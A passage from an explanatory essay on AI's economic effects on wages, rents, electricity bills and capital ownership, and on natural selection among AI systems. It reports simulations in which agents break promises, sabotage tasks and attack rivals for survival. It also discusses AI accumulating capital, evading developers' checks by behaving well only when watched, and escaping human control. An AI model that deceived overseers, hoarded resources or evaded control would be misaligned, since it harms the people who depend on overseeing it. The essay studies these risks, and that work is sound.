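The wage halves and rent increases fivefold. Income rises from 1.00 to 1.85 for a worker who owns one plot, and falls from 0.70 to 0.35 for a worker without land. A worker needs to own about 0.29 of a plot to be as well off as before. The machines also earn about 316 units, and their owners receive what is left after upkeep.

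Better technology could restore the wage. If everything became twice as productive, the wage would return to 0.70 and rent would rise to about 3.00. If total labour grew by 10% a year, productivity would have to grow by 2.9% a year to keep wages level. But such technology raises wages and rents in proportion, so a landless worker could still rent only 0.23 plots, and may be able to buy as many clothes as before but no longer afford the same house.

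Korinek and Stiglitz proved a general version of this result. When one more machine joins the economy, it earns what it produces and also shifts income from existing workers to the owners of whatever is scarce. In the example, the first unit of machine labour reduces 100 workers' wages by 0.21 units in total and raises rents by the same amount. If nothing were in fixed supply, investors could expand everything else along with the machines, and wages need not fall. Even then, workers could lose, as in a city Korinek and Stiglitz describe where rich owners take the central locations and workers have to live further out and commute for longer.

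The effect of automation on rents depends partly on how much AI output people want once it is cheap. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply, and finds that automation raises rent exactly when it lowers total spending on the automated good. Suppose people spend £40 on software and its price falls by 90%. If they then buy five times as much, they spend £20 and have another £20 to bid for housing. If they buy twenty times as much, they spend £80 and have £40 less for housing.

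### The return of Malthus

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population growth keeps living standards close to subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz think this describes human history well until about when he wrote. Since then, capital and technology have grown faster than population in the advanced countries, and families have chosen to have fewer children.

The concern is that machines could restart the competition for resources. Human biology changes slowly, so the cost of raising and feeding a person is unlikely to fall quickly. But the cost of computing power has halved about every two years. At that rate, the money that maintains one machine today would maintain 32 equally capable machines in ten years.

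At first, people would hardly notice any competition, because AI would put only modest pressure on prices and much of what it needs, such as silicon, is of little use to people. Its growth would look like an ordinary rise in productivity. Later, the growing AI population would bid up the price of land and energy. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if many couples decided that they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children. This process would be hard to recognise because birth rates have already fallen in many countries for other reasons.

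Hanson (2001) reached a similar result with an earlier model. In it, expensive computers do only the jobs at which they are much better than people, which raises wages. Cheap computers take over the remaining jobs and lower wages. The machine population then grows so quickly that consumption per machine also falls, and neither people nor machines can live well on their labour alone.

Korinek concludes that if machine productivity keeps growing, the human wage and the human population both tend to zero in the long run, with three exceptions. People survive if they keep all the rent, if machines have no use for the fixed factors that human consumption requires, or if human labour remains essential for something machines need. The second exception is the economic equivalent of separate niches in ecology, and the third is Butler's argument from dependence.

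Korinek and Stiglitz also admit that the fixed factor may not be fixed. They estimate that people use about 0.1% of the energy that the Earth receives from the sun. Energy use would reach the full amount in almost 350 years if it grew by 2% a year, and in about 72 years if it grew by 10%. The limit therefore matters for a rapidly growing machine economy, though not for planning for 2035.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

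Matthew Barnett wrote an essay for the research group Epoch AI about AI that can replace people in every kind of work. He guessed that human wages had roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

Barnett expects different bottlenecks at different times. At first, AI workers might multiply faster than factories and railways, leaving less equipment for each worker. New technology could offset this for many years, but he argues that innovation cannot continue forever, since even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down. In a population of only people, wages would stop falling near human subsistence, because below that level fewer workers would survive. With AI, wages could keep falling to the cost of running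 a machine that does the same work.

The argument about physical limits shows that growth must end at some point, but gives little reason to expect that before 2125. Growth would end by then only if AI sped up research so much that most possible discoveries were made within a century. Barnett presents his probabilities as guesses, and they take into account his expectation that regulation, distrust of AI and a preference for human service will protect some wages.

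Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. Barnett accepts this but denies that it protects wages. Suppose an AI system can translate 100 pages or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can translate one page or teach one lesson. The AI system gives up 10 pages for every lesson and the person gives up only one, so the person should teach. But if abundant AI lowers the price of a translated page to one penny, nobody will pay the person more than 10 pence for a lesson, so the person will have a job that pays too little to live on.

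The economist Philip Trammell worked out general conditions under which full automation would lower wages. They depend on what happens to output when labour and capital both double, and on how closely machines can substitute for people.

| Effect of doubling labour and capital | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
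| Output doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Only one of the six combinations reliably lowers wages, and Barnett's long-run argument and the land example both rely on that combination. In the middle row, machines can make people richer while doing nearly all the work. For example, if output is (√K + √L)², where K is capital, including machines, and L is human labour, then one unit of each gives an output of 4 and a wage of 2. Increasing capital to 100 units raises output to 121 and the wage to 11, but labour's share of output falls from 50% to 9%. Pascual Restrepo has shown that this share can fall to zero in a fully automated economy.

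The table assumes that all capital is alike. If automated factories draw investment away from the tools that people use, wages can fall even when doubling the inputs doubles output.

Barnett regards Trammell's conditions as almost the same as his own, so they disagree mainly about which row describes the world. Trammell notes that natural resources receive only a small share of income today, suggesting that crowding is a weak force. If that share were 5% instead of 30%, and capital grew along with labour, a tenfold rise in both would lower wages by 11% rather than by half. But today's small share is better evidence about the next decade than about the next century, because it might not stay small. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if other inputs cannot easily replace land, landowners receive a growing share of income as everything else becomes abundant.

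Other critics object to treating AI as labour. Power looms and cargo trains also replaced workers, yet wages rose during industrialisation because people were still needed to run the machines and to work in new industries. This is a good argument as long as some jobs remain that machines cannot do, but Barnett assumes that AI can do the new jobs too.

Barnett's forecast is about wages, and he is broadly optimistic about human welfare, since people could live on investments, state benefits or charity even if their wages were too low to buy enough food. In the table of landownership, when people own all the land and machines do much of the work, rent provides half of what people live on. Barnett fears that people could lose such property through expropriation or violence and have no wage to fall back on.

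### What data centres have done to electricity bills

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects about 1,000 by 2030, which implies growth of roughly 16% a year. If the supply of electricity were fixed, like the land in Korinek's model, other customers would already be paying more because of data centres. Researchers who have studied this in the United States disagree about whether data centres have raised or lowered other customers' prices.

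*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centres lowered household electricity rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024, and attributes this to spreading the grid's large fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a utility sells a million megawatt-hours a year, with $100 million of fixed costs and $40 of fuel and other running costs per megawatt-hour. Its average cost is $140 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 200,000 megawatt-hours that cost $80 each to supply, the average falls to $130. If they cost $200 each because new supply is scarce, the average rises to $150.

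Comparing states with many and few data centres could be misleading, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highways planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would go. But highways may have affected electricity prices in other ways, such as by attracting industry, and their planned length predicted data centres only weakly. Watten works at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result.

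Researchers at MIT used utility data from 2010 to 2024 and estimated that data centres raised household electricity prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The increase was largest at investor-owned utilities, at 5.6%, and customers of cooperatives saw none.

*Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that supplied them, by a team from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. The team attributed about 4% of the rise in household power prices between 2020 and 2025, and about 15% of the rise in industrial prices, to new data centres. The household share comes to $1.70 for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The team found a clear increase only from data centres that rent space to other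 firms, not from those the big technology companies run for themselves. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) compared postal areas whose bills had been similar before a data centre opened and found an increase of about $0.90 a month, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect is easier to see in wholesale markets, where utilities buy power. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) modelled these markets for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. According to EconoTimes, it estimated that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationwide and 15% in Northern Virginia by 2025. Roughly half of the extra money paid to generators went to power stations that would have run anyway. The owners of these stations, like the landowners in the example, earn more without producing more.

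Expected demand can raise prices too. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the eastern United States, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future peaks. Its market monitor attributed 63% of the price increase in the 2025/26 auction to data centres, which cost customers $9.3 billion, according to IEEFA's *Projected data center growth spurs PJM capacity prices*. Prices partly reflected forecasts, so some customers are paying to supply data centres that companies may never build.

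Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, estimated how data centres would affect household electricity costs in Texas in 2030. Developers there have announced 371 projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts. In the study's main case, these would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs in summer, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission lines for the rest. If developers could build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase would be 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

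These results conflict less than they appear to, because a new customer can lower bills while a grid has spare capacity or can add it more cheaply, but raises them when supply is tight. Similarly, Gause's two species grew together until they had used up the spare food. The effects also vary widely between places and households, which the national averages don't show. Poorer rural households bear a disproportionate share of the burden, according to a study covered by CBS News in *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

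### Connections, sites and water

Location can matter more than the total amount of electricity. Zhou and colleagues placed the same 5-gigawatt load at different points on the Texas grid without building anything new. In Houston, about 35 gigawatt-hours of demand went unserved over a summer. In Childress, a small town in north Texas, the shortfall was 18,700 gigawatt-hours, more than 500 times as much.

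Much of this scarcity results from planning. If new gas plants could go only where gas plants already stand, and nobody built transmission lines, serving all the announced projects would require an average investment of $16.7 billion a year. Allowing new lines would reduce that to $4.5 billion. The shortage is of transmission lines rather than energy, and people can build more lines, although west London's experience shows how long this can take.

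Meta's 2.2-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana needs about twice as much power as New Orleans uses at its peak, and about $3 billion of new infrastructure, according to Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025). Martin and Peskoe argue in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill* that utilities attract such customers with discounts and recover the money from the public. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from these costs. More than 300 organisations had joined by October, but their promises do not include figures for household bills before and after the pledge, so it is hard to check whether they have kept them.

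Residents can also refuse a site, however much a developer offers. Watten and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly 70% of Americans opposed having a data centre near them. Legislators in several states have proposed bans on new construction, and many towns have imposed moratoriums. RealClearWire's *The Electricity Myth* (2026), an opinion piece that defends data centres, reported that communities and developers had rejected or cancelled more projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Korinek's model, in which land goes to whoever can pay the most, leaves out this kind of power.

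Water use is one of residents' main complaints about data centres, along with noise and electricity demand. Competition for water is more local than competition for power, because moving water over long distances is expensive. A data centre in a dry valley can therefore compete seriously with nearby farms for water, even if the industry uses little in total. The operator can often reduce the centre's water use with a different cooling system, but this usually requires more electricity, which shifts some of the competition from water to power.

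Competition for land is mainly over particular sites, as in west London. A data centre needs a plot with power, fibre-optic cables and planning permission, and most farmland lacks at least one of these. Barnett's scenario, in which computers push up the price of land until food is unaffordable, would require far more computers or far better connections in the countryside.

### The bidders are still people

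In all these cases, companies made the bids with money from customers and investors. Some of the people whose bills rise also use AI or own shares in technology companies, directly or through pensions. When a power station's owner earns more because of a data centre, the gain goes to the owner's shareholders. Data centres have moved income between groups of people, sometimes from poorer to richer ones, but none of it has gone to the machines. The world of 2026 is still in the rows of the landownership table where people own everything.

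Korinek sees signs in the national accounts of a change. He calculated that in 2018 about 18% of US spending went to investment, which he counts as spending absorbed by machines, and 68% to human consumption. He thinks the true share for machines is higher because companies record much of their spending on AI as ordinary expenses. But investment has always been a large part of the economy, and it includes office buildings and houses. A high share shows that people are spending a lot on machines, possibly for their own benefit.

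He also suggests that large technology companies are early examples of artificial agents, because they absorb resources, accumulate wealth and leave shareholders with little control. That is a problem of corporate governance older than AI. Directors can still close a data centre, and creditors can seize it. If its customers leave, it soon can't pay for electricity. In Korinek's machine economy, the data centre would keep bidding for electricity because its customers would be other machines.

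## Wages, savings and who owns the capital

A growing machine population drives wages down if land and energy are fixed. If investment can expand almost everything machines need, wages can rise while people's share of income falls towards zero. What people can afford then depends more on what they own than on their work.

### Wages measured in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two assumptions. People discover how to do every kind of work with computers, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the supply of computing power grows without limit. Each kind of work has a cost, α, which is the computing power it takes to replace one worker. If L people and Q units of computing power are assigned to a task, the amount of work done is:

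X = L + Q/α

Work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, simply has a high α. Restrepo doubts that many patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless system with the skills of a team of experts.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work increases or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. This may include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. Computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its price would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth using computing power to do it.

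Suppose an economy needs only bookkeeping and nursing, and its output is the square root of the product of the two. It has 100 workers, who can do either job. One unit of computing power replaces a bookkeeper, and four units replace a nurse.

| Computing power | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
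| 3,600 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1% |

Up to 100 units of computing power, computers replace bookkeepers, who become nurses. Between 100 and 400 units, all workers are nurses, and wages rise because each nurse has more bookkeeping to work with. At 400 units, it becomes worthwhile to use computers for nursing too. From then on, every extra unit adds 0.25 to output, however much computing power there already is. A nurse does the work of four units, so the wage is 4 × 0.25 = 1.00. A hospital would not pay more, because it could buy computing power instead.

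Restrepo proves that output takes this form for any economy with constant returns, in which doubling all inputs doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, the formula is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Y is output, A is the output from one unit of computing power, Q is the economy's total computing power, and H is the computing power needed to replace every worker. In the example, A is 0.25 and H is 400. Supplementary work adds a limited amount, because the cost of automating it also caps its wages. The labour share cannot exceed H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

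Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023. By these figures, eight billion brains did 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing as the machines. Computing power would have to double 17 to 23 times to overtake the brains.

In Restrepo's extended model, wages can keep rising if computers also do scientific research, because better technology raises the value of work done by people as well as by computers. Suppose computing power grows by 10% a year and new ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (his parameter β is 2). Output then grows by 15% a year and wages by 5%, so labour's share of income still tends to zero.

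### Better off than when?

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a few of them set up a zone where people worked exactly as they used to, they would earn the old wage there. If that wage were higher than their current one, moving them there would raise total output. But in competitive markets every such move has already happened, so the current wage must be at least as high as the old one.

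The argument fails if the zone needs something scarce that AI also uses, as in Korinek's example where the wage halves because land is fixed. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. A worker who owns no land would not receive the rents.

The proof compares wages with those in an economy without AI, so workers can still earn much less than they did the year before. Suppose computing power in the example reaches 10,000 units before anyone knows how to automate nursing. A nurse then earns 5.00. When software that can automate nursing arrives, output rises from 1,000 to 2,600 and the wage falls to 1.00, which is still double the original 0.50. Restrepo expects sudden losses like this if a lack of software limits automation, but a gradual rise in total wages if a lack of computing power limits it.

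In *Discussion*, their published response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that the world has already automated a good deal of work. They consider it much less certain that workers would gain from automating the rest. They point to evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain so much political power that workers no longer receive what they add to output.

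Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns. Rare earth minerals could limit growth however much computing power there is. People also change what they buy as they become richer, and some of what they buy may have to come from people. A computer cannot replace an athlete, for example, because spectators value human struggle and achievement. They concede that this need for human work would not stop growth, since an economy can grow without automating every task. But if people spent a constant share of their rising incomes on human performers, performers' pay would keep up with output.

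Their remaining objection is that computing power may not keep growing quickly. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They cite an analysis of computer vision, which found that employing people would remain cheaper than automating many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But their own figures show faster progress in language models. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, and hardware became 45 times more efficient. Together, these improvements cut the cost of a given level of performance by almost 80% a year.

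### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, then more complex ones. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, perhaps because the brain's abilities are finite, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there is no limit, some work always remains for people, and wages may rise forever.

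Even then, the outcome depends on a race. Automation crowds workers into the tasks that remain, which makes labour less scarce. Investment provides more machines for the automated tasks, which makes labour scarcer. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Yearly growth in wages |
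|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation helps workers up to a point and then harms them. Wages can collapse while people still have work that only they can do. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, wages start to plunge when machines can do about 83% of tasks, and fall by about 85%.

Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In the slower case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the faster one, they collapse after about three years. Wages in these simulations fall by nearly two thirds, from about 1.40 to 0.50. But a worker in the model would also earn 0.50 with no automation, so the result is compatible with Restrepo's proof. The two models differ mainly in their starting point for comparison.

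In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. Societies could create such a tail by reserving some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. But if an input in fixed supply receives just 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow.

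After full automation, output in their model grows by 18% a year, but only because households save 56% of it. That is about three times the share of US spending that Korinek counted as investment. If households saved 30%, growth would be 5%.

Automation seems to have raised wages so far. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. It also finds that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level at which wages would be highest, so more automation should raise wages. These estimates come from economies in which people remained essential, so they are weak evidence about one in which people are no longer essential.

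### What comparative advantage guarantees

As in the earlier example of translation and teaching, comparative advantage can give people work that pays too little to live on. In the nursing example, it leads people to specialise in nursing, because that is where they save the most computing power. If both jobs came to need a tenth as much computing power, people would still specialise in nursing and the wage would still be 1.00. If nursing alone became as easy to automate as bookkeeping, the wage would fall to 0.50 but no lower, since workers could produce that much without computers.

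The principle guarantees only that people do at least as well by trading as they would by using what they own without trading, not that they own enough to live on. Suppose a tenant farmer grows £8,000 worth of food a year, and an AI company offers the landlord £10,000 for the field. The farmer has to leave, and the best job available pays £500 a year. Taking the job is a gain from trade because the alternative is no income, but nobody could live on £500 a year.

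Comparative advantage also does not reserve any occupation for people. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. In the last row of the nursing table, computers do 98% of the nursing. No economic law ensures that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

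### Sharing the income from machines

A small labour share need not harm people who own the machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which physical capital, including chips and robots, needs instructions from either people or AI. Software can be copied onto whatever hardware is available, so once AI can do all essential tasks, hardware limits growth. The income shares of labour and AI software then both tend to zero, and the owners of hardware receive nearly all income.

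Few people own much capital. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

They favour *universal basic capital*, which would give everyone an unsellable stake in the capital stock. Its value would grow with the economy, unlike a fixed cash payment. If capital income starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year, a fixed payment of 10 falls from 10% of that income to 2.3% after 30 years, whereas a tenth of the shares still brings in 10%. A tax on capital could pay for a basic income that rises at the same rate. But this would leave ownership concentrated, and the owners would have reason to hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments.

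A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, would reduce inequality at first, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to become irrelevant as software's share of income shrinks. Consumption taxes would work for longer, but could fail once machines used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Most of these measures would work better with international agreement, because capital can move to countries that tax it less.

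### An economy with two kinds of owner

All these policies redistribute income among people. Growiec and colleagues also describe a dual economy, in which AI systems keep some of what they earn and use it to acquire physical capital. Competition might lead managers to give AI systems this authority, or the systems might take it. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly accepts that successful AI-run corporations would accumulate resources.

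In the dual economy, AI respects human property, and people keep saving and investing. But the AI-owned part grows faster, so the human-owned share of the total shrinks towards zero. Measured inequality might even fall, because standard statistics would cover only people. In the equations, income going to AI has the same effect on a country as income going to foreign owners. Growiec and colleagues add that the two parts could conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that AI might then stop respecting human property.

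They do not estimate how quickly the human share would shrink, but this is simple to calculate. If AI-held capital grows g faster each year than human-held capital, the ratio between them grows at rate g. If AI starts with 1% of all capital, the ratio is 1 to 99, and AI holds half after ln(99)/g years.

| AI's growth advantage | Years until AI holds 10% | Years until it holds half | Years until it holds 90% |
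|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 240 | 460 | 679 |
| 3 points | 80 | 153 | 226 |
| 10 points | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 20 points | 12 | 23 | 34 |

A difference in spending could produce the 3-point advantage. If all capital earns 5% a year, and AI reinvests everything while people spend 3% of their wealth each year, AI's capital grows by 5% and people's by 2%. After 153 years people own only half of the capital, but their half is about 21 times what they started with. They would be able to buy many more manufactured goods, but AI could still outbid them for land.

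A 20-point advantage is harder to explain. If machines earned 23% a year, people could buy shares in them too, and the gap would again depend on how much each side spent. AI could grow 20 points faster only if people were unable or unwilling to invest in the most profitable part of the economy. Access to investment therefore matters at least as much as AI's growth rate. Growiec and colleagues assume that the human economy is relatively stagnant, but they don't explain why.

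### Would AI systems accumulate anything?

The dual economy requires AI systems that earn, save and reinvest for themselves. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether AI agents develop economic relations without being told what strategy to follow. They ran 24 small simulated worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 for each call to its model. An agent that ran out was shut down. Each day the agents could work on three cybersecurity tasks, which gave 14, 22 and 34 units to an agent that solved them. The agents could also send messages, vote and give each other energy.

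In a separate world without tasks, the agents sent 76 public messages but never transferred energy. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, which had tasks, they made 86 transfers, including loans. Thirty of these transfers kept alive an agent that would otherwise have lacked the energy for its next daily charge. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers, so paid work did not always lead to exchange.

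The main experiment compared elected leaders who could assign tasks with elected leaders who had no power, under whom a computer assigned tasks at random. Giving leaders power increased inequality in both model families, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines access to work with energy holdings. The result barely met the threshold for statistical significance that Zhang and Shang had set in advance. Leaders with power gave themselves more tasks, but fewer days passed with no work assigned. One candidate promised another agent a task in return for its vote, won, gave the tasks to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

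Zhang and Shang then changed one feature at a time. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued each other. When running out of energy had no consequences, transfers fell from 41 in the comparison worlds to 1, yet the agents kept competing for tasks and trading votes for them. The experiment cannot show whether the agents value access to work for its own sake or are imitating how people usually behave around elections and scarce jobs in the human writing their models were trained on, and either may be true.

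In the main experiment, the agents earned 944 units, about a quarter of what they used. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days, while one that did nothing and made no calls would have lasted about 12. The agents also had no way to buy an asset that would earn more energy. The experiment shows that agents can bargain over scarce work, but it therefore provides no estimate of how much they would save or invest.

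The goal that people give agents can strongly affect what they do with their resources. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models energy that they spent by generating text and earned by answering questions. When told to maximise their own energy, the agents in the basic version never donated any. When told to maximise the group's energy, one of them used 29% of its actions to donate, and some donors ran out. The agents could also sabotage jobs using little energy, but only one of the models did so, four times in all. The researchers ran each version only five times and warn that different wording could change the results.

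In an earlier simulation, described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami placed agents with no explicit survival goal on a grid where moving, staying still and reproducing all used energy. When energy was scarce, some agents put their own survival ahead of an assigned task and attacked competitors. A tendency to protect resources can therefore appear without instruction, at least in a setting that resembles a survival game.

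Earning money in the real economy proved much harder. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with internet access, long-term memory and real budgets. They removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and told the agents they were artificial life. None earned enough to keep going before a starting balance of $600 ran out, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had written.

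Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' design and websites that require phone numbers and proof of being human. They also found that models that solve assigned problems well are much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. Newer models outperform the ones in the study, and websites may become easier for agents to use, so the $5 is a poor guide to what agents could earn in ten years.

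Capital could also accumulate under AI control without any such ability or desire. An owner could instruct software to reinvest all profits indefinitely, much as some founders of charitable trusts have tried to bind their successors. The capital would still belong to people as long as someone could cancel the instruction and spend the money.

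## When markets favour machines that copy themselves

An AI lineage, like wheat, can spread without owning anything, as long as people keep copying it. Biologists, philosophers and economists disagree about whether this process would favour AI that serves people or AI that is merely good at multiplying.

### Three conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* Members of a population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must multiply faster than others because of their differences. None of these conditions requires genes or living things, so software can meet them too.

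Firms adapt AI models to different jobs, which creates variation. A copy of a model behaves much like the original, and firms run more copies of models that bring in customers. Suppose the pushier of two sales agents leaves 5% more copies each month than the other. If it starts with 1% of the market, it will have half after about eight years, without anyone having to decide that sales agents should be pushier.

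Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, predicted in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this kind of competition would produce selfish AI, which pursues its own interests with little regard for people. His first premise is that competition between firms and between armed forces will weaken safety measures until selection has more influence than anyone's intentions on which AI systems survive. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

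He illustrates the argument with a fictional story. Companies at first check what their AI systems do, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking costs money. They then give the systems vaguer goals, bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Some companies tell their systems never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. A system with the weaker rule has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies copy whatever does well.

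How much an AI system gains by breaking rules depends on enforcement. If breaking a rule saves a company £100,000 and carries a 10% chance of a £500,000 fine, the company gains £50,000 on average. If the chance of a fine rises to 30%, it loses £50,000 on average, and competition favours the law-abiding system. Governments can therefore change what competition rewards, as long as they can still detect offences.

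Hendrycks thinks careful developers could not solve the problem alone, because less careful ones would outcompete them. He also expects AI to evolve quickly, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. A million generations in 80 years would mean a new one every 42 minutes. Companies still take months to train a leading model, but they can change its instructions in seconds, so how fast AI evolves depends on which kind of change matters.

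### What breeders can control

Boudry and Friederich object that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do. Owners often kill or stop breeding dogs that attack people, so selection has made many breeds gentle. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test, nearly all AI in 2026 is domesticated, because people decide which systems to train, release and withdraw.

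Withdrawing copies of a variant can outweigh its market advantage. If customers complain about the pushy sales agent and its developer withdraws a tenth of the copies each month, the number of copies relative to its rival's changes by a monthly factor of 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, so the agent gradually disappears.

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for lethality while keeping full control of its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce results no firm intended, but they doubt that technological competition closely resembles natural selection. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, redesign a whole system at once, and borrow improvements from a rival's products, whereas biological evolution works mostly through small changes that parents pass to their offspring.

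In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They find the comparison with animal breeding too reassuring, because farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect their control of the herd, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it harder to control.

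In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and uses passwords may get better at evading restrictions as it gets better at its job. Boudry is right that the ability to escape control is different from a tendency to do so, and selection would have to produce the tendency.

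Imperfect control of AI reproduction would favour variants that evade it, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Antibiotics have a similar effect when they kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. A version of the pushy sales agent might be polite whenever its developer is likely to be checking. If the developer finds and withdraws only 2% of the copies each month, their number still grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03.

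Boudry and Friederich consider some arguments about deceptive AI circular, because an AI system must already have selfish motives in order to hide them. This is a fair objection to stories about scheming machines, but the polite sales agent needs no hidden motive. Boudry agrees that evolution can produce deception without any intention to deceive, but he points out that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception has so far been a disadvantage. However, companies respond this way only to the deception they notice.

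Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 tasks, but it would occur about ten times a day in a system that handles a million tasks daily. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. But an AI developer who misses a fault may release it in millions of copies, far more than the few dogs affected by a breeder's mistake.

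The number of breeders also matters. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers with different preferences bred crops without central control. He thinks such variety makes AI in general less likely to become selfish. He may be right about most AI, but a single escaped lineage could cause serious harm. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of releasing AI that reproduces without human control, the chance of at least one such release within a year would be 63%.

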